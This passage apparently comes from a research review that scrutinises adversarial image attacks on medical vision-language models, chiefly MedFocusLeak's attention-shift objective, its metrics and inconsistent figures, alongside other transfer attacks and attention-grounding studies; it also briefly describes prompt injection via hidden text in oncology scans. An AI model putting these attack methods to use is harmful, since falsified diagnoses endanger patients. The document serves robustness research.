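At the same budget, the objective raised MTR by 0.19 on Qwen2.5-VL and Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 0.09 on MedVLM-R1. Without it, MedFocusLeak scored lower than M-Attack on all three models, so its advantage over M-Attack came entirely from the objective. This fits the researchers' argument that models tend to ignore content planted in the background.

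But the objective also changed the images more. AvgSim fell from 0.88 to 0.85 when the researchers added it, even though the limit on each pixel stayed the same. The full attack at 8/255 has the same AvgSim as the version without the objective, and most of the advantage disappears when these two are compared. The full attack is 0.02 higher on Qwen2.5-VL, 0.07 higher on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.01 lower on MedVLM-R1.

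This comparison is imperfect because the two versions have different budgets and AvgSim is a crude measure of how much an image has changed. Still, it suggests that the added objective may have helped in the ablation mainly by pushing the attack to make larger changes within its budget, whether or not attention moved in the target models. An objective unrelated to attention, adjusted to produce the same AvgSim, would have been a useful control.

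The choice of surrogates mattered at least as much as the attention-shift objective. Ghosh and colleagues also removed the four CLIP models one at a time. Without the one trained on the LAION image collection, MTR fell to 0.32 on Qwen2.5-VL, 0.04 on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.03 on MedVLM-R1. On all three targets, removing either of two other CLIP models also reduced MTR more than removing the attention-shift objective did. This suggests that features shared by the surrogates and targets are a major reason the attack transfers.

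### What a high MTR means

The judge compares two answers from the same model without seeing the correct diagnosis. If a model misses a tumour on the clean scan but reports it on the attacked scan, the judge should give a high rating because an important detail changed, even though the attack corrected the answer. An MTR of 0.48 therefore does not mean that the attack caused a misdiagnosis in 48% of cases. Ghosh and colleagues had reference findings for all 1,000 images, so they could have counted how many correct answers became wrong.

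A model's answers can also change without an attack. *RVLM* (2026) describes a system that uses a VLM to examine brain MRI scans and chest X-rays in several steps. In repeated runs on unaltered scans, the system found the most obvious features every time but reproduced subtler ones only 67% to 78% of the time. The models that Ghosh and colleagues attacked may be more or less consistent than this system, but their paper doesn't compare two clean runs.

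Ghosh and colleagues fixed the random seed and the settings that control how a model selects words, so a run is repeatable on the same image. But if the pixels change, a tiny shift in the probabilities can change a word early in the answer, and the rest may then diverge. Adding random noise of the same strength to the same squares would show how much of this happens without any attempt to mislead the model. This control would be particularly useful for BioMedlLama-Vision's MRI results, where every attack produced a high MTR.

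Ordinary variation affects all the attacks, so it is less of a problem when comparing them, and it can't easily explain why the attention-shift objective raised MTR by 0.19 on two models. But it makes it hard to say how much damage the full attack caused.

The judge also adds some variation. *RadMatch* (2026), a study of automatic scoring for radiology reports, includes repeated runs of a judge called CRIMSON that uses GPT-5.2. The score was the same in every run for 62% of report pairs in one collection, 50% in another and 19% in a third. Averaging over many scans reduces this kind of random variation, but it would not remove a consistent preference. In MedFocusLeak, GPT 4.0 both writes the false findings and judges the results, and its instructions for both tasks favour small changes to diagnostic details.

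The rating scale makes low scores hard to interpret. An attack that leaves the clinical meaning intact should get 0.2 or 0.3, which is about the MTR on Gemini 2.5 Pro and MedVLM-R1 without the attention-shift objective. The attack may usually have had no effect, or a few attacks may have succeeded while the judge rated many other answers close to zero. Ghosh and colleagues do not publish the distribution of ratings. In one place they call the score a "Medical Success Rate", so it might be the share of ratings above some threshold, but they give no threshold.

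FOA-Attack's score of 0.07 on GPT-5 is ambiguous for the same reason. If the judge followed its instructions, GPT-5 often described the wrong type of scan or added unrelated information, so the attack may have had a strong effect that is scored as a failure. Or GPT-5's answers may have barely changed, and the judge rated them lower than its instructions allow. In that case, ordinary variation in GPT-5's answers must also be small, or it would have raised the score.

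### Numbers that do not agree

Nearly all the MAS values in the main table equal MTR multiplied by AvgSim, without the square root that the published formula requires. On GPT-5, for example, MedFocusLeak has an MTR of 0.48 and an AvgSim of 0.85. Their product is 0.408, the figure that appears in the text, but the published formula, a geometric mean, would give 0.64.

The surrogate ablation table does use the geometric mean, except in its last entry, so comparing the two tables is misleading. Removing the largest of OpenAI's CLIP models appears to increase MAS on Qwen2.5-VL from 0.63 to 0.66, although MTR falls from 0.75 to 0.52. If both MAS values were geometric means, MAS would fall from 0.80 to 0.66.

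The same attack ranks first on a model under either formula, because taking the square root keeps the values in the same order, but its percentage lead is smaller with the geometric mean. MedFocusLeak's MAS on GPT-5 is about 23% higher than AttackVLM's when calculated as a product and about 11% higher when calculated as a geometric mean.

The text also overstates this lead by understating the strongest baseline. Ghosh and colleagues write that MedFocusLeak nearly doubled the strongest baseline's MAS of 0.225 on GPT-5, but the best baseline in their table is AttackVLM, with 0.330. The 0.225 figure is closer to M-Attack's 0.220. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the text compares MedFocusLeak with a baseline MAS of 0.274, while AnyAttack has 0.320 in the table.

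The attention ablation has a similar conflict. For Qwen2.5-VL without the attention-shift objective, the table lists an MTR of 0.55, but the text lists 0.585. The published MAS of 0.484 is consistent with 0.55, so 0.585 is probably an error. If 0.585 were correct, the objective would have raised MTR by about 0.16 instead of 0.19.

In the ultrasound table, the columns for BioMedLlama-Vision and GPT-5 are labeled "predicted", which the paper does not explain. The label might mean that the values are estimates rather than measurements. They also seem to be included in the main results, since MedFocusLeak's overall MTR for each model matches the plain average across the six image types. Without ultrasound, BioMedLlama-Vision's average would rise only from 0.68 to 0.69, and GPT-5's would stay at 0.48.

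The word "predicted" also appears in the discussion of the attention-shift objective, where Ghosh and colleagues call the version without that objective "Predicted Ablation-1". This may be a leftover label, or it may refer to the models' predictions. But the ablation is the paper's main evidence for its claim about attention, so readers need to know that the researchers measured every value.

Ghosh and colleagues claim that MedFocusLeak benefits more from a larger perturbation budget than M-Attack and FOA-Attack do, but the table they cite gives results at different budgets only for MedFocusLeak. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, MedFocusLeak's MTR improved unevenly, from 0.33 at 4/255 to 0.34 at 8/255 and 0.48 at 16/255.

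Not all of these errors favour MedFocusLeak, and its MTR is still the highest in every comparison with the earlier attacks. But the errors make small differences, and MAS in particular, less trustworthy.

### Moved attention or injected content

Ghosh and colleagues say that their attack makes a model rely on the altered background and ignore the evidence of disease. For that explanation to hold, the attack must move attention in the surrogates, and that shift must transfer to the target model and change its answer. They measure only the change in the answer and report no attention weights, occlusion tests or localisation scores for any target. The weights of at least Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL are public, so the researchers could have checked whether attention moved in those models.

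Another possible explanation is that the model responds to the altered squares much as it would to a false label on the scan, because the target image contains the false finding as written text. This is the replacement effect from the theory, and it could occur even if the model still gave the diseased area most of its attention.

The attack's other ablation offers some support for this. Ghosh and colleagues compared the full attack with an image-only and a text-only version:

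| Version of the attack | Qwen2.5-VL | Gemini 2.5 Pro | MedVLM-R1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Image only | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Text only | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Full attack | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.39 |

The text-only version achieved at least 80% of the full attack's MTR on each model, and nearly all of it on MedVLM-R1. This is consistent with the written finding causing much of the full attack's effect. But Ghosh and colleagues do not explain exactly how they built these versions or whether both kept the attention-shift objective, so the comparison is only suggestive.

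Text inside images is a known concern in medical AI. In *OCR-Mediated Modality Dominance in Vision-Language Models*, Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026) tested ten VLMs on tumour detection in 600 brain MRI studies, with and without text embedded in the images. They warn that attackers can exploit a model's ability to read if the system treats such text as trustworthy. Misleading captions are a related problem. In the tests for *Aloe-Vision* (2026), a family of open medical VLMs, GPT-5.2's performance dropped significantly on adversarial inputs, especially those with misleading captions. In MedFocusLeak, the target model receives only features that resemble those of written text, and these features may have a weaker effect than words the model can read.

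A simple test would compare each wrong answer with the false finding the attacker planted. If the model were reading injected content, the two should often match. If the attack only hid the real evidence, the model should more often miss the disease or fall back on a common diagnosis. MTR can't distinguish these outcomes because the judge does not see the planted finding.

A more direct experiment would plant the correct finding in the background and keep the attention-shift objective. Hiding the evidence should still harm the diagnosis, although the planted text might make up for the loss. Planting neutral text would avoid that problem. Ghosh and colleagues ran neither experiment, so their results fit either explanation or a combination of the two.

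### Tests on newer models

MedFocusLeak was tested only on models from 2025 or earlier, and there appears to be no published test on later ones. Other transfer attacks still work on newer commercial models, at least with non-medical images.

In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) extended FOA-Attack. They tested the extension in August 2026 on 1,000 pairs of ordinary images, with the same budget as MedFocusLeak, 16/255. They tried to make a model describe one image in each pair as if it were the other. They counted an attack as successful when GPT-4o rated the similarity between the descriptions of the attacked image and the target image at 0.5 or higher.

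Their attack succeeded 55.7% of the time on GPT-5.6 Luna, 61.4% on GPT-5.6 Sol, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. It matches image features and has no attention-shift objective, so an attack can transfer to recent models without one.

Two other attacks worked on 2026 models. The one in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) succeeded 69.2% of the time on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) includes tests on versions of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash that reason before they answer.

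These experiments also raise questions about MedFocusLeak's baselines. On six commercial models, Jia and colleagues found average success rates of 39.7% for FOA-Attack, 34.8% for M-Attack and 0.6% for AnyAttack. In the medical experiment the order was nearly reversed, and AnyAttack did far better than FOA-Attack on both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The difference may come from the models or the images, but the scores also measure different things. Jia and colleagues require the answer to resemble the target. MTR is higher for a plausible change of any kind and lower when the answer leaves the original medical context. If FOA-Attack's target image came from another context, moving the answer towards that target could have lowered its MTR. Ghosh and colleagues do not specify which target images they used for the earlier attacks.

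*Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* is the closest test on newer medical models, though it uses a different kind of attack. It covers two sizes of MedGemma and the general model Qwen3-VL 4B. The attacker repeatedly queries the target model and uses the scores it assigns to possible next tokens, so the attack needs no surrogate. More than 40% of attacks changed the answer on multiple-choice questions that the models had initially answered correctly. This figure is easier to interpret than MTR because each success is a new error.

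## Attacks with and without an attention objective

Ghosh and colleagues found that MedFocusLeak scored higher with an attention-shift objective, but they did not measure attention in the models they attacked. Other researchers have recorded attention in open general-purpose models during an attack, which shows whether it shifts. Other attacks on medical models use no attention objective, so they show whether an attacker needs one to cause a wrong diagnosis.

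### The attention-sink attack

The attack by Wang and colleagues has an attention objective, but it draws attention to a token in the model's answer, not to the image background. The attacker has the model describe an image, then finds the token in its answer whose internal vector is most similar to the average vector of the image and prompt. The attack then alters the image so that later tokens attend heavily to this token, which becomes an attention sink. A second loss term moves the token's vector closer to that average. The aim is to make the model produce more false statements after the sink.

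The researchers attacked four open models with perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 8/255 and asked each model to describe photographs in detail. GPT-4 checked every sentence against human annotations. The table shows the percentage of false sentences. For random noise and for the attack, this is the highest percentage across the three budgets tested.

| Model | Unaltered images | Random noise | Attack |
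|---|---:|---:|---:|
| InstructBLIP | 62.9% | 63.3% | 68.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.6% | 59.1% | 65.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 58.1% | 63.4% | 64.6% |
| Shikra | 53.0% | 56.1% | 57.9% |

More than half of the sentences were false before the attack, which raised that share by 4.9 to 6.5 percentage points. Random noise, which does not target attention, produced most of this increase on MiniGPT-4 and Shikra. It had almost no effect on InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5, so there the attack must have done more than disturb the image.

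Wang and colleagues show that attention changed in one example, where LLaVA-1.5 describes a man with a bowl of cereal. Early in the attack, the attention sink was the word "items". By the 18th step, it was a punctuation mark, and the answer began with "The image features a woman". Attention to this sink can't have directly caused the model to write "woman", because that word comes before any punctuation in the answer and a token can attend only to earlier tokens.

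Two other tests by Wang and colleagues also suggest that sinks are not the only cause. OPERA, a method for reducing false statements, penalises sink-like attention patterns as the model generates text. With OPERA, 43.7% of MiniGPT-4's sentences about unaltered images were false, and the attack raised this to as much as 60.8%. Wang and colleagues suggest that OPERA works on natural sinks but is less effective against deliberately created ones.

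In the other test, they stopped the model's answer just before a sink appeared. This shortened answers by 45% on average, but attacked images still led to more false content than unaltered ones. If sinks caused all the additional errors, stopping early should have removed those errors, unless the method failed to detect some sinks.

The transfer results are also hard to explain by sinks alone. Images that Wang and colleagues altered using LLaVA-1.5 raised Shikra's percentage of false sentences by 10.9 points, about twice the increase from attacking Shikra directly. An attack computed on Shikra should be better at creating sinks in Shikra. The transferred attack's larger effect may reflect variation in the measurements, or the altered images may mislead the model in another way.

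### Attention shifts without an attention objective

*Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Kwak, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presented SAGA, an attack that makes a VLM describe a photograph as if it matched a text chosen by the attacker. SAGA uses an attention map from the open model Qwen3-VL-8B to select which regions to alter and in what order. Its loss has no attention term and measures only how well the altered image matches the chosen text according to CLIP surrogates.

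Kwak and colleagues tested whether attention maps identify vulnerable regions by pairing ten photographs with five target texts. For each of the 50 pairs, they made one small change to each of 20 randomly selected regions and measured its effect on the attack's loss. Changes to regions with more attention tended to have larger effects. The correlation was positive in most layers of Qwen3-VL-8B and two sizes of LLaVA, and strongest in layer 29 of Qwen3-VL-8B.

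The experiment measures how much a region affects the loss, not whether Qwen3-VL-8B answers incorrectly. All 1,000 measurements come from the same ten photographs, so they are not 1,000 independent samples.

In a larger experiment with 1,000 pairs of photographs and texts, Kwak and colleagues altered only the tenth of the patches that received the most attention. They measured attention in Qwen3-VL-8B before and after the attack. Multiplying their average weights by the number of patches gives these approximate shares of the total:

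| Part of the image | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| Most-attended 10% of patches, which the attack altered | 39% | 20% |
| Next 10% | 10% | 14% |
| Remaining 80% | 51% | 65% |

Attention to the altered region fell by half, even though the attack had no attention objective. Kwak and colleagues emphasise that the next 10% of patches gained the most attention per patch, about 2.5 times as much as the remaining 80%. But the remaining 80% cover a much larger area, so they received about three-quarters of the attention that the altered region lost. If a lesion occupied the altered region of a scan, the attention map would show a shift to the background.

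Softmax explains most of this pattern. Suppose the attack lowers the scores in the altered region $H$ and leaves all other scores unchanged. If $m_H$ is that region's original share and $\Delta_H$ is the share it loses, any other region $R$ with an original share of $m_R$ gains

$$m_R \cdot \frac{\Delta_H}{1 - m_H}.$$

The other regions therefore gain the lost attention in proportion to what they already had. For the averages above, the formula predicts gains of 3.2 percentage points for the next 10% of patches and 16.5 for the rest. The actual gains were about 4.3 and 14.1, so the attack must also have changed some scores outside the region it altered.

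One of the paper's checks of this formula cannot be correct as described. Kwak and colleagues report a correlation of 0.41 between the predicted and actual average gains across all patches outside the altered region. The weights add up to one, so both averages must equal the attention lost by the altered region divided by the number of other patches, and the correlation should be exactly 1. Their separate correlations for the next 10% of patches (0.36) and the remaining 80% (0.70) do not have this problem.

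Altering a random region elsewhere in the image also reduced attention to the most-attended patches, moving it mainly to the patches that originally had the least. A shift of attention to the background can therefore be a side effect of an ordinary attack, so observing one does not show that the attack depended on it.

Kwak and colleagues also compared versions of SAGA that altered different regions. They counted an attack as successful when a language model rated the similarity between the description and the target text above 0.5:

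| Regions altered | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL 235B |
|---|---:|---:|
| High attention | 51.8% | 64.8% |
| Random | 47.2% | 62.9% |
| Low attention | 46.2% | 60.5% |

High-attention regions were the best targets, but only by a few points. M-Attack, which used the same surrogates, succeeded 36% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. SAGA's success rate was about 16 points higher, and still 11 points higher when it altered random regions. The regions grew during the attack, so the high-attention and low-attention versions probably overlapped in the later stages, which would reduce the difference between them.

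Attacking only the most-attended region reduced the success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash to 31%. Kwak and colleagues explain that other regions can still support the original description. This is similar to the theoretical point that redirecting a few attention heads may not be enough to hide the evidence.

SAGA succeeded least often on Gemini 3 Pro among the closed models and on Gemma 3 4B among the open ones. On Gemma 3 4B, whose architecture MedGemma 1.5 shares, it succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 18% for the best earlier attack. Kwak and colleagues did not test medical images, so the success rate on scans could be higher or lower.

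Kwak and colleagues show that attention moves during an attack and that attention maps can help an attacker choose regions. They do not show that the movement causes the wrong description, because they measured attention in Qwen3-VL-8B but attack success in other models, and they did not test what happens when attention is held fixed.

### Attention in surrogates and targets

An attacker who moves attention in a surrogate may fail to move it in the target. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, compared the most important 20% of patches in maps from LLaVA and several image-text models. The overlap with LLaVA, measured as IoU, was 0.112 for one CLIP model and 0.109 for another. Two random selections of 20% would have an IoU of about 0.11 on average, so these two CLIP maps were no better than chance at identifying LLaVA's most important patches.

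This is a problem for the explanation of how MedFocusLeak works, because its named surrogates are all CLIP models. If their attention has little in common with the target's, moving it to the background would not necessarily move the target's attention there. The attack could still transfer through features the models share. The comparison covers only one VLM and uses ordinary photographs, and attention maps may agree more closely on medical images.

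Zhang and colleagues had better results with Grad-ECLIP, a method that finds the patches most relevant to a caption. It combines a patch's attention weight with a measure of how the patch's value vector affects the match between image and text, so it includes information that an attention map leaves out. Grad-ECLIP's overlap with LLaVA was 0.223. Hiding the patches it selected also removed more of the original keywords from the model's captions than hiding the same number of random patches did.

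Their attack, GDA, concentrates its changes on these patches. The loss makes the altered image's features less similar to those of the original image and its caption, and separately disrupts the patches that match each noun phrase. The loss has no attention-shift objective. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to caption photographs, GDA succeeded 81.7% of the time, compared with 63.7% for VT-Attack, the strongest earlier attack they tested.

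Part of this advantage may come from a larger effective budget. Zhang and colleagues give a limit of 8/255, but in their formula this is an average over the whole image. A pixel with three times the average relevance can change by nearly 21/255. If the other attacks kept every pixel within 8/255, GDA could make much larger changes to the most relevant parts of the image.

A comparison using PNA gives some evidence that attention contributes to an attack. PNA treats attention weights as constants when computing gradients, so the attack can't directly optimise how patches attend to one another. Adding PNA to an existing attack reduced the success rate from 41.8% to 22.6% on LLaVA, but only from 24.2% to 22.6% on Qwen2.5-VL.

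The attack therefore worked even without a direct gradient through the attention weights, although the weights could have changed as a side effect. The experiment also concerned attention inside the surrogate's vision encoder, not attention from text to image patches.

### Chest X-rays on GPT-4.1

Zhang and colleagues also tested GDA on 100 chest X-rays from the COVID-19 Radiography collection, sampled evenly from four classes: normal, COVID-19, viral pneumonia and lung opacity. They asked GPT-4.1 to choose a class, state its confidence and describe its findings. It chose the wrong class for 61% of the altered images.

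The effect of the attack is unclear because Zhang and colleagues do not report GPT-4.1's accuracy on the unaltered X-rays. In their other classification experiment, they counted only images that the model had initially classified correctly, but in the X-ray study they describe any misclassification as a success. If GPT-4.1 had already misclassified 30 of the 100 images, the attack would have added only a net 31 errors. They also do not report a test with random noise on these X-rays.

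The four classes make some initial errors likely. "Lung opacity" describes an appearance on an X-ray, while COVID-19 is a disease that can cause it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the two are hard to distinguish.

Their example shows this kind of error. GPT-4.1 diagnosed the unaltered X-ray as lung opacity and described patchy opacities in both lungs. For the altered image, it diagnosed COVID-19 with the same high confidence and described patchy ground-glass opacities, mainly in the outer and lower parts of the lungs. Both responses describe lung abnormalities, so there is no sign that the alteration made the model rely on irrelevant background. GPT-4.1's attention weights are not public, and its written findings are only indirect evidence of which parts of the image it used.

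GDA also may not have focused on the diseased areas. It is set to find relevant patches using a short general description of the image. If that description is only "a chest X-ray", the attack could spread its changes across the whole chest. The experiment shows that many wrong answers on X-rays can occur under an attack without an attention-shift objective, but not which region caused them.

### Attacking the structure of an image

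Despite the title of their paper, *Forbid Your Attention*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) did not include an attention term in their attack's loss. They targeted the structure of an image, which they studied using a Fourier transform. This represents an image as a sum of wave patterns, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Phase largely determines where edges and shapes appear, while amplitude is more closely related to texture and style.

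When Liu and colleagues combined the phase of one image with the amplitude of another, the predictions of LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4, Qwen2-VL and Intern-VL followed the image that supplied the phase 86% to 89% of the time. They also found that the similarity of cross-modal attention was 0.80 to 0.86 when they preserved phase and 0.41 to 0.44 when they preserved amplitude.

These results suggest that attention depends on the structure of an image, but they do not establish that a change in attention causes a wrong answer, because changing the phase changes the contents of the patches as well as the attention weights. Liu and colleagues also did not compare attention before and after their own attack.

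The attack changes only the parts of an image with strong edges or contours, which cover about a fifth of its area. With full access to the model and a perturbation limit of 8/255, it produced the attacker's chosen answer on 86% to 90% of ImageNet photographs across models. Liu and colleagues also tested closed models with up to 100 queries per image. On ImageNet, success rates ranged from 49.1% on Gemini 2.0 to 57.2% on Claude 3.7.

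Restricting the attack to structural regions appears to have helped a great deal. With the same basic loss, the success rate on LLaVA-1.5 was 54.5% when the attack could change the whole image and 81.1% when it could change only these regions. The unrestricted attack can make every change the restricted one can, so a perfect search would do at least as well with the whole image. The restriction must therefore have helped the search find an effective change, but the result does not show that an attacker has to target those regions.

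Liu and colleagues also say that one term in the loss encourages changes in phase, but the published formula penalises them. Adding this term reduced the success rate on LLaVA-1.5 from 81.1% to 78.3%.

The main results are also less trustworthy because, for four of the six open models, all three scores for the attack on ImageNet are identical to those on a separate collection of DALL-E images. This is unlikely to happen by chance, and Liu and colleagues do not explain it.

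The attack may be less effective on medical images. Liu and colleagues report that it works less well when the object is small or the image has weak edges or low contrast. A small lung nodule or a faint opacity can have all of these properties. The study did not test medical images, so its high success rates are not estimates of how often the attack would change a diagnosis.

### Altering evidence or drawing attention away

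SAGA and GDA target regions that a model already uses, while MedFocusLeak alters the background and leaves the outlined diagnostic region unchanged. As the 16-patch example showed, changing the diagnostic patches can affect the answer without moving attention, but false content in the background has little effect unless it receives more attention.

An attention-shift objective may therefore help mainly when an attacker can change only the background. This would explain why MedFocusLeak without its attention objective scored below M-Attack. M-Attack can change the whole image, including the diseased area, and does not need to draw attention away from it.

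SAGA's results complicate this explanation. Its low-attention version had no attention objective but was nearly as successful as the high-attention version on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probable overlap between regions could explain this result, as could the vision encoder's mixing of information between patches.

The choice of region also determines what a successful attack can show. If the attacker changes the lesion, the model may give a wrong answer because the evidence has changed, so the attack cannot test whether the model ignores intact evidence. An attack on the background can test this if the lesion's pixels and tokens stay the same, but Ghosh and colleagues did not check the tokens.

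### Medical attacks without an attention objective

The query-based attack on MedGemma, described earlier, used no attention map or attention objective. Its evaluation gives clearer evidence of harm than GDA's X-ray test because it includes only questions that the model answered correctly before the attack.

CoDA alters images in ways that could plausibly occur in an imaging pipeline. These changes reduced the accuracy of Rad-CLIP, a radiology model, on chest X-rays from 85.5% to 28.0%. CLIP-style models have no cross-modal attention, so a shift in it can't explain the loss, although attention between patches inside the image encoder may have changed.

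CoDA's result cannot be compared directly with those of attacks that limit the change to each pixel, because a change in overall brightness or contrast could alter many pixels by more than 16/255 and still look normal to a radiologist.

SPARTA, another attack on medical models, changes an image's frequency content so that the same alteration works with different prompts. Attention from text to image depends partly on the prompt, so an attack that works across prompts is unlikely to rely on the attention pattern for one question. Liu and colleagues' attack on general images was similarly stable, producing the chosen answer 87.8% of the time with the original prompt and 86.5% with a paraphrase. These results do not rule out a role for attention, because an alteration could shift attention in a similar way for every prompt.

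An attacker can mislead a model more simply by writing hidden text on the image that tells the model what to report, which does not require computing a perturbation from gradients. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on Vision Language Models in Oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) hid such instructions in medical images. Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Reka Core and GPT-4o were all vulnerable.

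A model has to process text hidden in an image to follow it, which probably involves some attention to that region. But the attacker doesn't need to measure attention or draw it away from the lesion. The model could use the evidence of disease and still follow an instruction to report that the scan is normal.

### Whether an attention objective is necessary

An attacker does not need an attention objective to make a medical VLM give a wrong answer. The query-based attack and CoDA are the clearest evidence, because the results of each can be compared with the same model's results without an attack. GDA's X-ray test is consistent with this but is weaker evidence, because the number of errors on unaltered images is unknown.

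Attention may still play a part in these attacks. Kwak and colleagues found that attention moved even when the loss did not reward it, and the same could have happened in MedGemma. To find out whether the wrong answers depended on this movement, the researchers would have to prevent it and repeat the test. Rad-CLIP has no text-to-patch attention to move, so CoDA shows that a medical image-text model can fail without a shift in cross-modal attention. It does not show whether models that generate text, such as MedGemma, can also fail without one.

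It is also unclear how much an attention objective helps. The success rates of these attacks can't be ranked, because the researchers used different budgets and counted different outcomes:

| Study | Budget | Outcome measured | Use of attention in the attack | Attention measured during or after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 2/255 to 8/255 | False sentences | Objective draws it to an answer token | Yes |
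| Kwak and colleagues | 16/255 | Descriptions similar to a target text | Map selects the regions to alter | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues, X-ray test | 8/255 on average | Wrong classes | Relevance map sets the limit for each pixel | No |
| Liu and colleagues | 8/255 | Answers that match a target text | None | No |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 16/255 | Rated changes in diagnostic details | Objective draws it to the background | No |

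Requiring an attack to produce a target text is a stricter test than accepting any wrong answer, because an attack can damage a description without producing the one the attacker wanted. A long description also gives the model more opportunities to make a false statement than a multiple-choice question, which has only a few possible wrong answers. Rates of 61% on X-rays and 52% on photographs therefore do not show which attack is stronger.

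MedFocusLeak's ablation is the most direct test of an attention-shift objective on medical images, although the attack with the objective also changed the images more than the attack without it.

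## Whether attention decides the answer

An adversarial attack changes pixels, which can alter both the attention weights and the value vectors. To find out which of them decides the answer, researchers must change one thing at a time, for example by hiding a patch, swapping one component between two scans, or switching off an attention head. Most studies that do this involve no attacker and instead test whether an attention map shows which part of a scan led to the diagnosis.

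### Attention and radiologists' annotations

In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan tested attention maps on chest X-rays in three ways. They mainly studied MedGemma 4B, in its original form and in versions fine-tuned to answer reworded questions consistently. They also tested LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a general one.

The first test used 637 X-rays from the PadChest collection, on which radiologists had drawn boxes around the findings. Sadanandan and Behzadan selected the 10% of patches with the most attention and measured how well they covered each box. For comparison, they moved the box slightly, placed it far from the finding, or gave it a random size.

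In the original MedGemma, coverage was 3.7% for the radiologists' boxes, 4.2% for the shifted boxes, 4.8% for the boxes of random size and 5.2% for the distant ones. The radiologists' boxes clearly did no better than the shifted boxes, though the two may not differ, since the 95% confidence interval for the radiologists' boxes runs from 3.1% to 4.4%. The pattern was the same in nine groups of layers.

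If coverage means the share of a box that the selected patches fill, a random tenth of the patches would cover about 10% of any box. All four figures are lower, which suggests that many of the most-attended patches are near the edges of the image, where there are few boxes. Attention sinks could produce this pattern.

The second test used 643 cases from CheXlocalize, in which radiologists had outlined ten conditions pixel by pixel. Sadanandan and Behzadan measured the share of each heatmap's total that fell inside the outline. They also used the "pointing game", which checks whether the brightest point is inside. Besides raw attention, they tried three methods that process attention or gradients further. None put more than 22% of the total inside the outline for any VLM.

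That limit is hard to interpret on its own, because an outline may cover only a small part of the image. Shuffled maps provide a better comparison. In the three MedGemma versions, the share of raw attention inside the outline was 4.3 to 6.6 percentage points higher than in the shuffled maps, so the attention contained some information about location. Fine-tuning all the layers raised the pointing-game score from 7.2% to 42.9%. Qwen3-VL scored 0% and LLaVA-RAD 0.2%.

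Sadanandan and Behzadan also tested two ordinary image classifiers trained on chest X-rays, DenseNet121 and ResNet50, to check that the method could detect a good heatmap. Both did significantly better than the shuffled control on every measure. But 20.9% of one classifier's heatmap fell inside the outlines, about the same as the best VLM result of 21.4%, so this measure does not clearly show that the classifiers do better than the VLMs.

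Neither test shows what a model used to reach its answer. An outline marks where a radiologist sees the finding, but a model may reach the same answer from something else in the image.

### Hiding one patch at a time

The third test measured the model's dependence on each patch directly. Sadanandan and Behzadan covered each of MedGemma's 256 patches in turn with a grey square and ran the model again. They recorded the margin $m$, which measures how strongly the model prefers its answer to the alternative. For the patch in row $r$ and column $c$, the effect is

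$$\delta_{r,c} = m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{occluded}}.$$

A positive value means hiding the patch weakened the answer. The 256 values form a causal map of the X-ray. Sadanandan and Behzadan measured the correlation between this map's ranking of the patches and the attention ranking, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Model | X-rays | Correlation | Attention inside the box | Causal importance inside the box |
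|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MedGemma, original | 474 | −0.098 | 8.7% | 14.8% |
| MedGemma, layers 15–19 fine-tuned | 474 | −0.050 | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| MedGemma, all layers fine-tuned | 474 | −0.168 | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 637 | −0.117 | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| LLaVA-RAD | 637 | +0.137 | 6.6% | 0.5% |

The confidence intervals for all five correlations exclude zero, but the correlations are small. Squaring −0.098 gives about 0.01, so the attention ranking accounts for roughly 1% of the variation in the causal ranking. The map is close to uninformative, and it would be wrong to assume that the dark patches matter most.

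Results on VinDr-CXR, a second dataset with radiologists' boxes, support this reading. On 300 questions from it, the correlations for the three MedGemma versions were slightly positive, between 0.053 and 0.061.

In Qwen3-VL, the box received 19.8% of the attention but only 3.1% of the causal importance. Such an attention map might reassure a radiologist because it highlights the right area, even though the answer depended mostly on other parts of the image.

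The occlusion test has its own weaknesses. A grey square over a black corner of an X-ray adds a bright object, and the model may react to that object even though the corner held no evidence. Sadanandan and Behzadan tried other fills and found no positive correlation with any of them, so the choice of grey does not explain the result. Hiding one patch at a time can also underestimate the importance of large findings. If an enlarged heart covers 40 patches, the model can still recognise it when one is hidden, so each patch appears unimportant.

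Integrated gradients, a method based on how the output responds to each pixel, did no better than attention. When Sadanandan and Behzadan measured only how much hiding a patch changed MedGemma's answer, regardless of direction, the size of the change had correlations of −0.21 to −0.28 with integrated gradients and −0.20 to −0.26 with attention. Either both methods fail in the same way, or part of the disagreement comes from the occlusion test.

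### What the other models add

LLaVA-RAD is the only model in the table with a positive correlation, but it hardly used the X-rays. Its answers were the same without the image 99.1% of the time. A rank correlation ignores the size of the effects, so a patch that changes the margin by 0.0002 ranks above one that changes it by 0.0001, even if neither could affect the answer. LLaVA-RAD's attention therefore correlates with patch effects that are close to zero.

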